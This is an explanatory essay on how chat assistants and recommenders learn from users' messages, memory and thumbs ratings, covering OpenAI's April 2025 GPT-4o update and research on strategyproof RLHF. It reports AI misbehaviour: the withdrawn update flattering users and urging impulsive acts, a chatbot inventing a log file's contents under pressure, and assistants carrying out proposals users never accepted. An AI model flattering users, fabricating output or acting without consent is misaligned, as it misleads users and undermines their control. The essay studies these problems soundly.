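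The five attempts to clear the conversation show how easily a system can misread a short message. After a debugging session, one user typed only "clear", apparently as a command. The chatbot replied, "Understood!" and offered further help. A system looking for signs of satisfaction might also misread "clear" as meaning that the explanation was easy to follow.

### Remarks and proposals that turn into preferences

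Assistants can also remember things that users never meant as instructions. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a person who once said they like Thai food. ChatGPT may consider this the next time they ask what to have for lunch. That is helpful if the person meant it as a general preference, but they may only have been choosing a restaurant to please a friend.

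ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that collects useful details from past chats without being asked. People who learned how memory worked in 2024 may still think that only saying "remember this" has a lasting effect, and so make casual remarks that the system may store as preferences.

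A mistaken memory does more harm as assistants get better at following what they have stored. On OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The figure covers how well ChatGPT applies preferences, not whether a remark expressed one.

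Sometimes the idea comes from the assistant. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches without asking first. The user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant may decline it as though the user had agreed.

To test for this, the researchers wrote 160 scenarios and placed them in simulated histories of 18 conversations each. In one version of each scenario the user accepted the proposal, and in the other the user ignored it. A good assistant should act in the first case and ask in the second. No combination of model and memory system got both right in more than 23% of pairs. An assistant that always asked would score zero on this measure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant acted without permission.

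A separate measure counts how often the assistant carried out a proposal that the user had ignored. With one model and memory system, this happened in 26% of cases. When the assistant could also see the text of the proposals, the figure rose to 53%, because the text didn't include whether the user had agreed. Adding that detail helped two of the models considerably but hardly helped a third.

The experiment used invented users and mostly small, cheap models, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. It does show why it is risky to treat silence as evidence of what a user wants. Someone who thinks an ignored suggestion disappears has no reason to type "no, ask me first". If the assistant stores the suggestion as an instruction, it attributes to the user a preference they never expressed, even indirectly.

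Users often realise only after sharing something that they want the assistant to forget it. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 such incidents from 146 people and sorted the information into 15 categories, including moments of emotional vulnerability, which privacy laws don't usually list. The survey included only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so it can't show how common the wish is. A temporary chat wouldn't have helped those who changed their minds afterwards, because users have to choose it before they start.

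Xu and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose categories of conversation in advance to keep out of the assistant's memory, though the assistant can still use the information in its current answer. Fifteen people tried the tool and found it easier to understand than deleting memories one by one. If they trusted it, people who fear lasting storage could give their real weight or income when they need advice, but it wouldn't reassure those who fear that staff will read the chat.

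### Insisting, scolding and saying thanks

Some users take a refusal to mean that the chatbot is unwilling rather than unable, and they push harder. When the WildChat chatbot declined to decode a cipher, one user replied, "You are able to give the output just give it". Another kept asking it to show a log file on their computer. The chatbot explained that it had no access and that the file name was only a placeholder, but after repeated requests it made up the contents of an example file.

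Insisting therefore got the user an answer, which could strengthen the theory that the chatbot had been holding back. It also gives a misleading picture of what users want. They prefer output to a refusal because they think the chatbot can produce real output. If they knew it would have to invent the result, many would presumably prefer the refusal. A reward model trained on their reactions could learn to reward compliance, even though the users wanted the contents of the file.

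Users who persist after a chatbot declines a request sometimes get a useful answer. When the chatbot told one user that an exact probability was too complex to work out by hand, the user asked for an approximation using the normal distribution and got an estimate with the reasoning behind it. The chatbot could attempt this new task, whereas the demand for the log file only repeated an impossible one.

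Politeness and scolding are hard to interpret for a similar reason. One user may thank an assistant because the answer was good, and another because they think polite users get better answers. Someone may scold it out of annoyance or because they expect harsh words to make it try harder. A system that treats thanks as approval and scolding as disapproval would misread the users who thank or scold to get better answers.

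Tone is part of the context, so it could affect the next reply, but users can't infer from this whether kindness or harshness helps. They can't infer it from the WildChat transcripts either, because people who scold a chatbot have usually had a bad answer already. A fair test would send the same request in different tones, in separate chats without memory, and compare the answers. To find out whether assistants treat habitually polite people better, researchers would have to repeat the test with memory on.

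### Theories that products have made true or false

Several of the misconceptions in the WildChat logs would be reasonable expectations today. One user asked, "do you remember our last convo?" The chatbot couldn't, but ChatGPT and Claude now often can if memory is on. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a standard feature. A user who asked the chatbot to run code could therefore be right or wrong to think it could, depending on the date and the user's subscription.

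What an assistant can do can depend on the type of chat. In the new version of Claude, incognito chats open in the older interface, where Claude can't create files or run code, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. A user who has seen Claude run code may wrongly expect it to do so in incognito. If they stop using incognito because it seems less capable, that doesn't mean they no longer care about privacy.

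One of the two participants who believed they had a personally trained ChatGPT was reluctant to share her account because she feared other people's messages would spoil the training. The weights weren't personal, so that couldn't happen. Her caution makes sense now, because with memory on, another person's chats can affect the account owner's answers, though the model still isn't trained separately for each user.

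Other theories used to be true. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. According to Anthropic, the system that replaced it for consumers keeps the related memories until the user deletes them separately. Someone who deletes a chat about a job they decided not to take may still get advice based on that chat.

Even people who understand a feature well can lose control when it changes. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", a list of settings for ChatGPT to follow. OpenAI then introduced a summary that updates itself, which the user found very disruptive. Some people can switch back to the explicit list, but only if they notice the change and find the setting.

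## Thumbs ratings and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

A user's rating of a chat assistant's answer can help change the model that everyone uses, while a remark in the chat may affect only that user's own chats. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and it sometimes shows two answers so the user can pick the better one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained partly on thumbs ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

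### From a thumb to a changed model

A choice between two answers is the easiest kind of rating to learn from. Engineers collect many prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one somebody chose, and fit a reward model that gives every answer a score *s*. They usually assume that the probability *P* of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *s*A − *s*B

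This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose A three times out of four, the left-hand side is log 3, so the reward model should score A about 1.1 points above B. The formula is like the choice rule for clicks, but without the *b*·*v* term for the effect people expect their choice to have.

A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so the reward model can instead predict the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up, as Meta's reward model did for Love reactions.

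According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training combines several such scores, or reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on each signal's weight.

Ratings can make a model better. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained reward models on users' feedback about false answers, combined with other labelled comparisons, and that this helped GPT-4 make up fewer facts than GPT-3.5.

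OpenAI also uses ratings to decide whether to release a model. It first gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, which answers they choose and how they use the model. A thumbs-up can therefore influence both how a model is trained and whether it is released.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

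The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is one likely cause among several.

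A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can lead training to favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If training adds the thumbs signal with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5. With a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher. But if engineers also add another signal that favours flattery equally, with the same weight, the flattering answer scores higher, although neither signal would have caused this alone.

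| Check before launch | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial had no detailed measure of flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the test scores and users' reactions |
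| Safety tests | Didn't block the launch | They focused mostly on malicious users |

The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups tends to do well in a test that counts them, whatever people mean by pressing the button. The expert testers were more useful because they could report a problem that nobody had thought to measure.

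Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help with people who enjoy praise at first and later regret following it, but it would help less with people who press the button for reasons other than satisfaction.

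### What people mean by a thumbs-up

A thumbs-up could mean at least five things. The table's last two columns are deductions, since no log records what people had in mind.

| Meaning | What the person expects the rating to do | What a reward model could wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | Nothing | The answer was better than one that a less polite person left unrated |
| Agreement | Nothing, or show support for an opinion | The answer was well argued |
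| Bookmark | Make the answer easier to find again | Reference material is better than answers people need only once |
| Tuning their own assistant | Improve their own later chats | Everyone wants what this person needs |
| A vote on the model | Improve answers for everyone | The person enjoyed the answer, though they were thinking of other users |

Nobody seems to have measured how common each meaning is. Cooper and Zafiroglu came closest with a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, but they asked about motives only among the 152 who had also submitted written feedback. The most common motive was contributing to the development of AI, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting a technical problem and suggesting improvements. The options didn't include thanking the assistant, agreeing with it, saving an answer or tuning one's own assistant. People who write comments may also care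 more about improving AI than those who only press a thumb.

In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, most people who thought their messages trained a model expected that model to be shared among users. But they were talking about what they typed, and people may have different beliefs about thumbs ratings.

In its account of the update, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a signal for training the shared model and mentions no effect on the rater's own chats. So people who press thumbs-up to tune their own assistant are probably mistaken. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it was building ways for people to influence their own chats with real-time feedback, so their belief could become true, as some early beliefs about memory did.

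A belief in personal tuning can also affect who rates. Suppose pressing a thumb button is a small nuisance, worth −0.5. Someone who expects a rating to improve each of their next ten chats by 0.2 has a sum of −0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 1.5 in the choice rule, and rates with probability 0.82. Someone who thinks their rating will make no difference among millions has a sum of −0.5, and rates with probability 0.38. If many people are like these two, the ratings will overrepresent people who misunderstand what the button does.

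Cooper and Zafiroglu note that users couldn't change a rating after submitting it. A person who gives a thumbs-up to travel advice and later finds the museum closed can't withdraw the rating.

### Enjoying flattery and misunderstanding the button

The April update doesn't show that users had false beliefs about what their ratings did. One person may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, even if they know the praise is empty. Another may believe the praise, and would withdraw their thumbs-up if they learned that the model praised every plan. The second person is wrong about the plan, but both give naive feedback, because neither is thinking about what the rating will do. If enough users rated this way, that would explain why the thumbs signal favoured flattery.

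Suppose a third person finds the praise tiresome but presses thumbs-up anyway, because they think the assistant works harder for people who rate it well. This feedback is strategic, and it is also misinformed if that belief is false. Their rating looks like any other thumbs-up in the log, and OpenAI published nothing showing how many people rated for this reason.

Ratings of Claude raise a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe risks were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. But in separate data from users who had given feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got thumbs-ups at an above-average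 rate.

Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show that these users had pressed thumbs-up. It suggests two explanations for the high ratings: immediate approval is a poor guide to people's long-term interests, and people may really want to defer to an assistant. Neither explanation requires users to misunderstand what the button does. Rating is also voluntary, so the people who rate may differ from those who don't.

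### Few people rate, and their next message says only a little more

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained any rating.

How often people give thumbs ratings varies by product. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of the people who used the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in late 2022 gave at least one thumb, though they rated only about 5% of its messages. Outside raters judged the liked messages good more often than the others, so thumbs carry some information about quality.

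In the ChatGPT survey, by contrast, 76% of people had used the thumbs, and over half of these said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey recruited people who had given feedback, so it can't show how common rating is. A person could also rate one answer in every session and still leave nearly all of ChatGPT's answers unrated.

Since ratings are scarce, researchers have tried to learn from what people type next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message. It found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of messages, 13 times as many as had ratings, and most of these were negative. They then checked the results in several ways:

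| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| With the person's own thumb | Significantly associated, but only 32 answers had both a thumb and a follow-up with a clear tone |
| With the judgement of two researchers | The same label in 75% of cases |
| With whether the person used the assistant again in the next four weeks | A correlation of 0.15 |

The follow-up messages give a fair idea of whether someone sounds pleased, but with a correlation of 0.15, tone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. Programmers may keep using an assistant that annoys them because it saves time, or stop using one they like because their project has ended.

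*Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes more discouraging results from an earlier public challenge, in which people rated fewer than half of their conversations with experimental chatbots. Their ratings didn't correlate with the praise and complaints they had voiced while chatting.

Estimates of how much feedback chat logs contain depend on what researchers count. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, the public collection that O'Brien and colleagues also used, and found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them and negative feedback in another 17%, which leaves about 1% for praise. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted rephrased requests and questions asking for more detail as negative feedback,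 whereas *WildReward* treated follow-up questions as neutral. The small sample may also explain part of the gap.

The broader definition is risky because a person who asks for more detail may be unhappy with the answer, or may have found it interesting enough to want more. People don't always agree on such cases. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and others, human judges barely agreed on the quality of an interaction (a kappa of 0.13). Automatic detection adds errors. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it missed almost two-thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none.

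Some users in the logs praised a model for answering improper requests, apparently to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. This can be a sensible tactic within one conversation, but a system that treats praise as a sign of quality would learn to give more such answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than a random sample.

They also trained small models on feedback from the logs, with mixed results. One method made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. After this training on WildChat data, the model Vicuna scored almost the same on short questions (6.15, up from 6.09) and slightly worse on harder ones (24.3, down from 26.0).

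Another method trained Vicuna on a stronger model's rewrites of the criticised answers. Vicuna scored higher on short questions when the stronger model was given the user's complaint than when it wasn't (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on harder questions (23.4 against 28.0).

Signals that users give without commenting have their own problems. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several, including whether the user replied at all. Training a chatbot to get replies produced more controversial messages than training it on any other signal tested, possibly because such messages provoked people into answering. A signal that combined joy with reply length cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

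Improving the quality of ratings may be more useful than collecting more of them. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. People gave better feedback when the system helped them overcome these barriers. Verifiability matters particularly when an assistant flatters its users, because someone who can't check whether their business plan is good can only rate how the answer sounds.

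### How one dishonest rater can change a model

People might also misreport their preferences on purpose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a rater could gain by doing this. In the paper's model, *k* raters each compare *n* pairs of answers. Every answer has known features, such as brevity, and every rater gives each feature a weight. To find an answer's value to a rater, multiply each feature by the rater's weight for it and add the results. The algorithm estimates the weights from the raters' choices and looks for the policy with the highest average value. Strategic raters choose as if they had different weights, to get a policy they like better.

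One of the paper's examples has two raters and two answers. The raters could be, say, a commuter who cares only about brevity and a researcher who cares only about sources.

| | Balanced answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sources | 0.5 | 0 |
| True value to the commuter | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the researcher | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to the commuter if they pretend to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
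| Total with the pretence | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the ratings are honest, the algorithm picks the balanced answer. If the commuter pretends to dislike sources as strongly as they like brevity, it picks the terse answer. This raises the commuter's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the researcher's from 0.5 to zero.

The damage can be much greater with more raters. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about a catchphrase. One answer has an accuracy score of almost 1. The other is full of emoji, which nobody cares about, and its only value is a faint trace of the catchphrase, worth 0.01 to the eleventh rater. The eleventh rater falsely reports a weight of 10 for emoji, which matches the combined weight of the other ten raters. If the second answer's emoji score is even slightly higher than the first answer's accuracy score, the algorithm picks the second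 answer, and the total value falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

The eleventh rater can get a weight of 10 without stating it, by choosing the answer with more emoji every time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a weight of 1 chooses an answer that is one unit better about 73% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 10 almost always chooses it. The algorithm therefore counts a perfectly consistent rater as one with strong feelings.

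This is a worst case, and it depends on the algorithm estimating each rater's weights separately. A reward model that pools millions of ratings would give one ordinary user much less influence. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real raters lie.

### A remedy and what it costs

An algorithm is strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result from lying than from being honest, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, a strategyproof algorithm achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value in the worst case.

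The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It implies that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must always follow the same voter. Suppose an algorithm always gives one of ten raters their favourite answer. That answer may be worth 1 to this rater and nothing to the others, while a different answer would be worth almost 1 to all ten. (Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit.)

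To do better, the paper adds an assumption, roughly that the assistant can adjust each feature without affecting the others. It then proposes an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.) The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average.
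3. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

Using the median limits how much a rater can change the result by exaggerating. In the emoji example, ten raters give emoji a weight of zero and one claims 10, so the average is about 0.9 but the median is zero. The median would still be zero if that rater claimed 1,000.

A rater can still gain a little by lying because the estimates are uncertain, but the maximum gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. It halves when each rater makes four times as many.

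The price is accuracy. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the paper's limit on how far the result can fall short of the best average value is

√(*d* / *k*) + *k* · √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from errors in estimating the weights. To keep the second term steady when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons. That is a lot to ask of people who rarely press a thumb. The 372 programmers at Google gave about 200 ratings between them, fewer than one each, which is far too few to estimate anyone's weights.

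The first term may also be too optimistic. Suppose two of five raters love jokes, with a weight of 5, and three mildly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The average is 1.4, so jokes would raise the total value, but the median is −1, so the algorithm removes them. The paper's proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which happens if tastes are spread evenly around the average. But if a million raters were split in the same proportions, the median would still be −1 and the algorithm would still remove the jokes.

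### Honest raters who misunderstand the mechanism

Proving that honesty is the best policy under an algorithm doesn't show that raters believe it. Someone who thinks the algorithm averages ratings may keep exaggerating after engineers switch to a median. Experience may not correct them, because strategyproofness guarantees only that lying doesn't help the rater. If lying doesn't hurt them either, they have no reason to stop.

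Raters can also give the algorithm misleading feedback without lying. Suppose six of eleven raters are doctors who think their ratings tune only their own assistants. They honestly rate answers full of medical jargon higher. Because the median rater is a doctor, everyone gets jargon, even though all six doctors would have preferred plain language if they had known that their ratings would also shape answers for patients.

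Using the median protects the other raters from one person with an odd strategy, but not from a mistake that most raters share. Folk theories spread through friends and the media, so many raters could easily make the same mistake. Telling the doctors that honest ratings serve their interests wouldn't help, because they were already honest, but it might help to teach them whose answers their ratings change.

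## Teaching people how the system learns from them

The doctors who rewarded jargon rated honestly, but they thought their ratings tuned only their own assistants. A designer who suspects a mistake like this can try to correct it before collecting ratings.

In the choice rule, correcting a person's belief changes only *b*, the number of extra items they expect. Their feedback becomes well informed, but they may still adjust it to influence what they are shown. User A, who held back because they expected five similar videos, would usually click after learning that only one follows. But A would still click less often than if clicks went unrecorded, because A minds even the one extra video.

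### A fifteen-minute lesson in 2012

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) reports an early test of such a lesson, using AuPair, an internet radio service the team built. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, explain what was wrong with one (too mellow, for example), or tell the station to prefer or avoid certain words.

The 62 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and only one knew any computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair picked songs. Both groups were told that it played similar artists, but only the group with the extra lesson learned that it judged similarity from the words used to describe each artist, and that rare words counted for more.

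A common version of this calculation divides the total number of artists by the number a word describes, and the word's weight depends on the logarithm of the result. AuPair had about 5,300 artists, so if "oldies" described 2,000 of them and "Merseybeat" described 50, the weights would be about 1.0 and 4.7. Someone who hasn't had the lesson may ask for oldies, see little change and decide that the control is broken. The lesson teaches people to ask for Merseybeat instead.

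Participants then used AuPair at home for at least two hours over five days. On the first and last days they answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get a particular result from the station. Each answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4 based on how many choices the person could rule out. Totals could range from −24, for someone who got every question wrong with full confidence, to +24.

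The taught group scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The taught group had learned the material quickly and remembered it, but the other group hadn't learned how AuPair worked just by using it.

The lesson's effect on feedback is less clear. The taught group wasn't significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and satisfaction was unrelated to how well people understood AuPair at the end. How much their understanding scores had improved since the first day mattered more. People who improved most were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, although improvement explained only about 7% of the variation. They also spent less time on AuPair and were slightly more satisfied (p = 0.053). In the taught group only, people who improved more also used the controls more (a correlation of 0.39).

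Kulesza and colleagues take this as evidence that better understanding led to better adjustments. But they randomly assigned only the lesson, and it may have helped people learn from experimenting with the controls, so that those who experimented most improved their understanding most. The count of control use also included skipping to the next song and looking up a song's features, so it measures activity more than the quality of feedback. The study didn't test whether AuPair ended up with a more accurate record of anyone's taste.

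### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have taught users of a current feed or chat assistant how it learns from them and then tracked their feedback. In the closest study, the music player experiment, a single sentence about what the algorithm counted changed how often people rated songs. Li and colleagues leave the link between people's knowledge of algorithms and their choice of feedback to future research. Users mostly teach themselves. In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 13 people had worked out by watching or guessing how recommenders behave, and nine had changed what they engaged with to "train" one.

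A large experiment gives some idea of what people can learn about modern ranking. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter, ranked by one of 25 rules that participants didn't know. Participants practised predicting which of two posts the rule would rank higher, with feedback on each answer, and then made more predictions without feedback.

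Five of the rules, including sorting by likes, by date and by writing quality as scored by a language model, used a single familiar idea and applied it much as people would. People predicted these rules correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20 and 50% for guessing. Some of the rules people found hard, such as ranking posts by their share of commas, were trivial for a computer, while the language model that scored writing quality is extremely complex. So an algorithm's complexity doesn't determine whether people can learn to predict it.

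People predicted several rules poorly, including one that mixed likes, retweets and views, which is discouraging because real feeds usually combine many signals. But participants had to work out the rule from examples, whereas a teacher could have told them. Those who described the rule completely correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, so finding the rule was harder than applying it. Most of them had one of the easy rules, though, and knowing a formula with a dozen weights might help much less. The task also covered only how a feed ranks posts, not how it would respond to a participant's own likes.

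### Telling raters how to judge

Telling the doctors that patients will also read the answers corrects a belief about what their ratings do, while still letting them judge which answers are good. Telling them to mark down jargon replaces that judgement with a rule.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons relies on an assumption about how they choose. Researchers usually try to make that assumption more realistic, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do.

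Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. An ordinary move cost one point, a coin was worth one, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers taught everyone these values first. They then tried to steer people towards one of two rules:

- Partial return adds up the points earned along the path shown.
- Regret measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play, including what the vehicle can still earn afterwards.

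Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. The best route scores 45, from five ordinary moves and the arrival. On one path, the vehicle makes three moves towards the destination. This path has a partial return of −3 and a regret of zero, because a final score of 45 is still possible. On the other path, the vehicle makes three moves away and picks up a coin on the last one. The partial return is −2, but the best possible final score is now 40, so the regret is 5. The coin path is therefore better by partial return, but the direct path is better by regret. If a rater picks the direct path and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what the rater values.

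The researchers tried three methods. They displayed each path's partial return or regret while people chose, trained people to calculate one of the two, or only reworded the question. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Method | Intended rule | People per group (with method / without) | Match without the method | Match with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
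| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% (not significant) |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% (not significant) |

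Displaying the numbers worked for both rules, partial return and regret, but engineers could rarely do this because they would need to already know the values they are trying to learn. Training also worked for both rules in the original game, but in a new game with a spaceship it worked only for partial return. Regret takes more effort to calculate, and people trained on it found it harder to concentrate. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference. Another rewording experiment, in a game with random tunnels, didn't significantly move people towards either of its intended rules.

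The training and rewording results are less certain than their p-values suggest. The tests treat hundreds of choices as separate observations, though only nine or ten people in each group made them. The researchers also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first rewording experiment, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

Choices that fit the rule better didn't always help the algorithm learn more. After training on partial return, the algorithm often failed to learn a good way to drive. A likely reason is that most comparisons were between paths of three moves. If the algorithm overvalues every move by ten points, both paths gain 30 points and the predicted choices stay the same. But if moving earns points, the vehicle can score highest by driving forever instead of reaching its destination. Comparisons with a path that reaches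 the destination early can expose the error, and adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

The untrained groups' results also suggest that an engineer could take the simpler approach of assuming that raters' choices follow regret, without training them. In the first training experiment, these groups' choices already matched regret 68.8% of the time and partial return only 53.7%. Training raters on regret increased the match with regret by less than seven percentage points.

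### Tidy ratings that nobody agrees with

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned what a coin is worth. Even there, people trained on partial return weren't giving their own opinion, because the question on their screen was which path had the highest score so far. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

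People who rate chat answers have their own values, and rating instructions can hide them. For example, a commuter may care only about brevity and a researcher only about sources. If both are told to choose the answer with more sources, they will agree every time. Engineers may see this agreement as a sign of good data, even though the data doesn't show that the commuter prefers short answers.

Such instructions make sense when a company wants to apply a standard, for example on factual accuracy, and doesn't need to know what raters like. The ratings then show how well people applied the standard. To learn raters' preferences too, the company could ask separate questions and keep the answers apart. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest something similar, using a lottery as an example. Partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

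### Does disclosure invite gaming?

People who know how a system learns can use that knowledge to mislead it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) measured this effect in a field experiment that varied how much people knew about a decision rule. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, but the loss was only about 8% for a method designed to account for manipulation. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the loss by designing for manipulation, at least in a setting like this one.

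Disclosure can also change people's choices even when they have nothing to gain. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people accepted or rejected proposed splits of $10, and neither side got anything if they rejected. The researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would encounter later, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the groups did not differ on larger offers. A second experiment found the same shift when only other people would encounter the AI.

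Participants sacrificed very little money. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. Their motives are also uncertain. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the researchers didn't ask about motives and that people may not have been thinking about future consequences. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports that possibility. In its three experiments, people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more overall, which suggests they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

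A system trained on these choices would overestimate how often people turn down a bad deal when no AI is learning from them, though it might still learn a norm they endorse. Engineers therefore can't assume that people who know they are training a system choose as they otherwise would.

Keeping the system's workings secret doesn't stop people from trying to steer it. Roughly half of the people in the surveys of feed users already steer their recommendations, using whatever theory they have. The fair comparison is therefore between people who act on an accurate explanation and people who act on guesses. Engineers at least know what explanation the first group read.

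### Lessons that outlast the system

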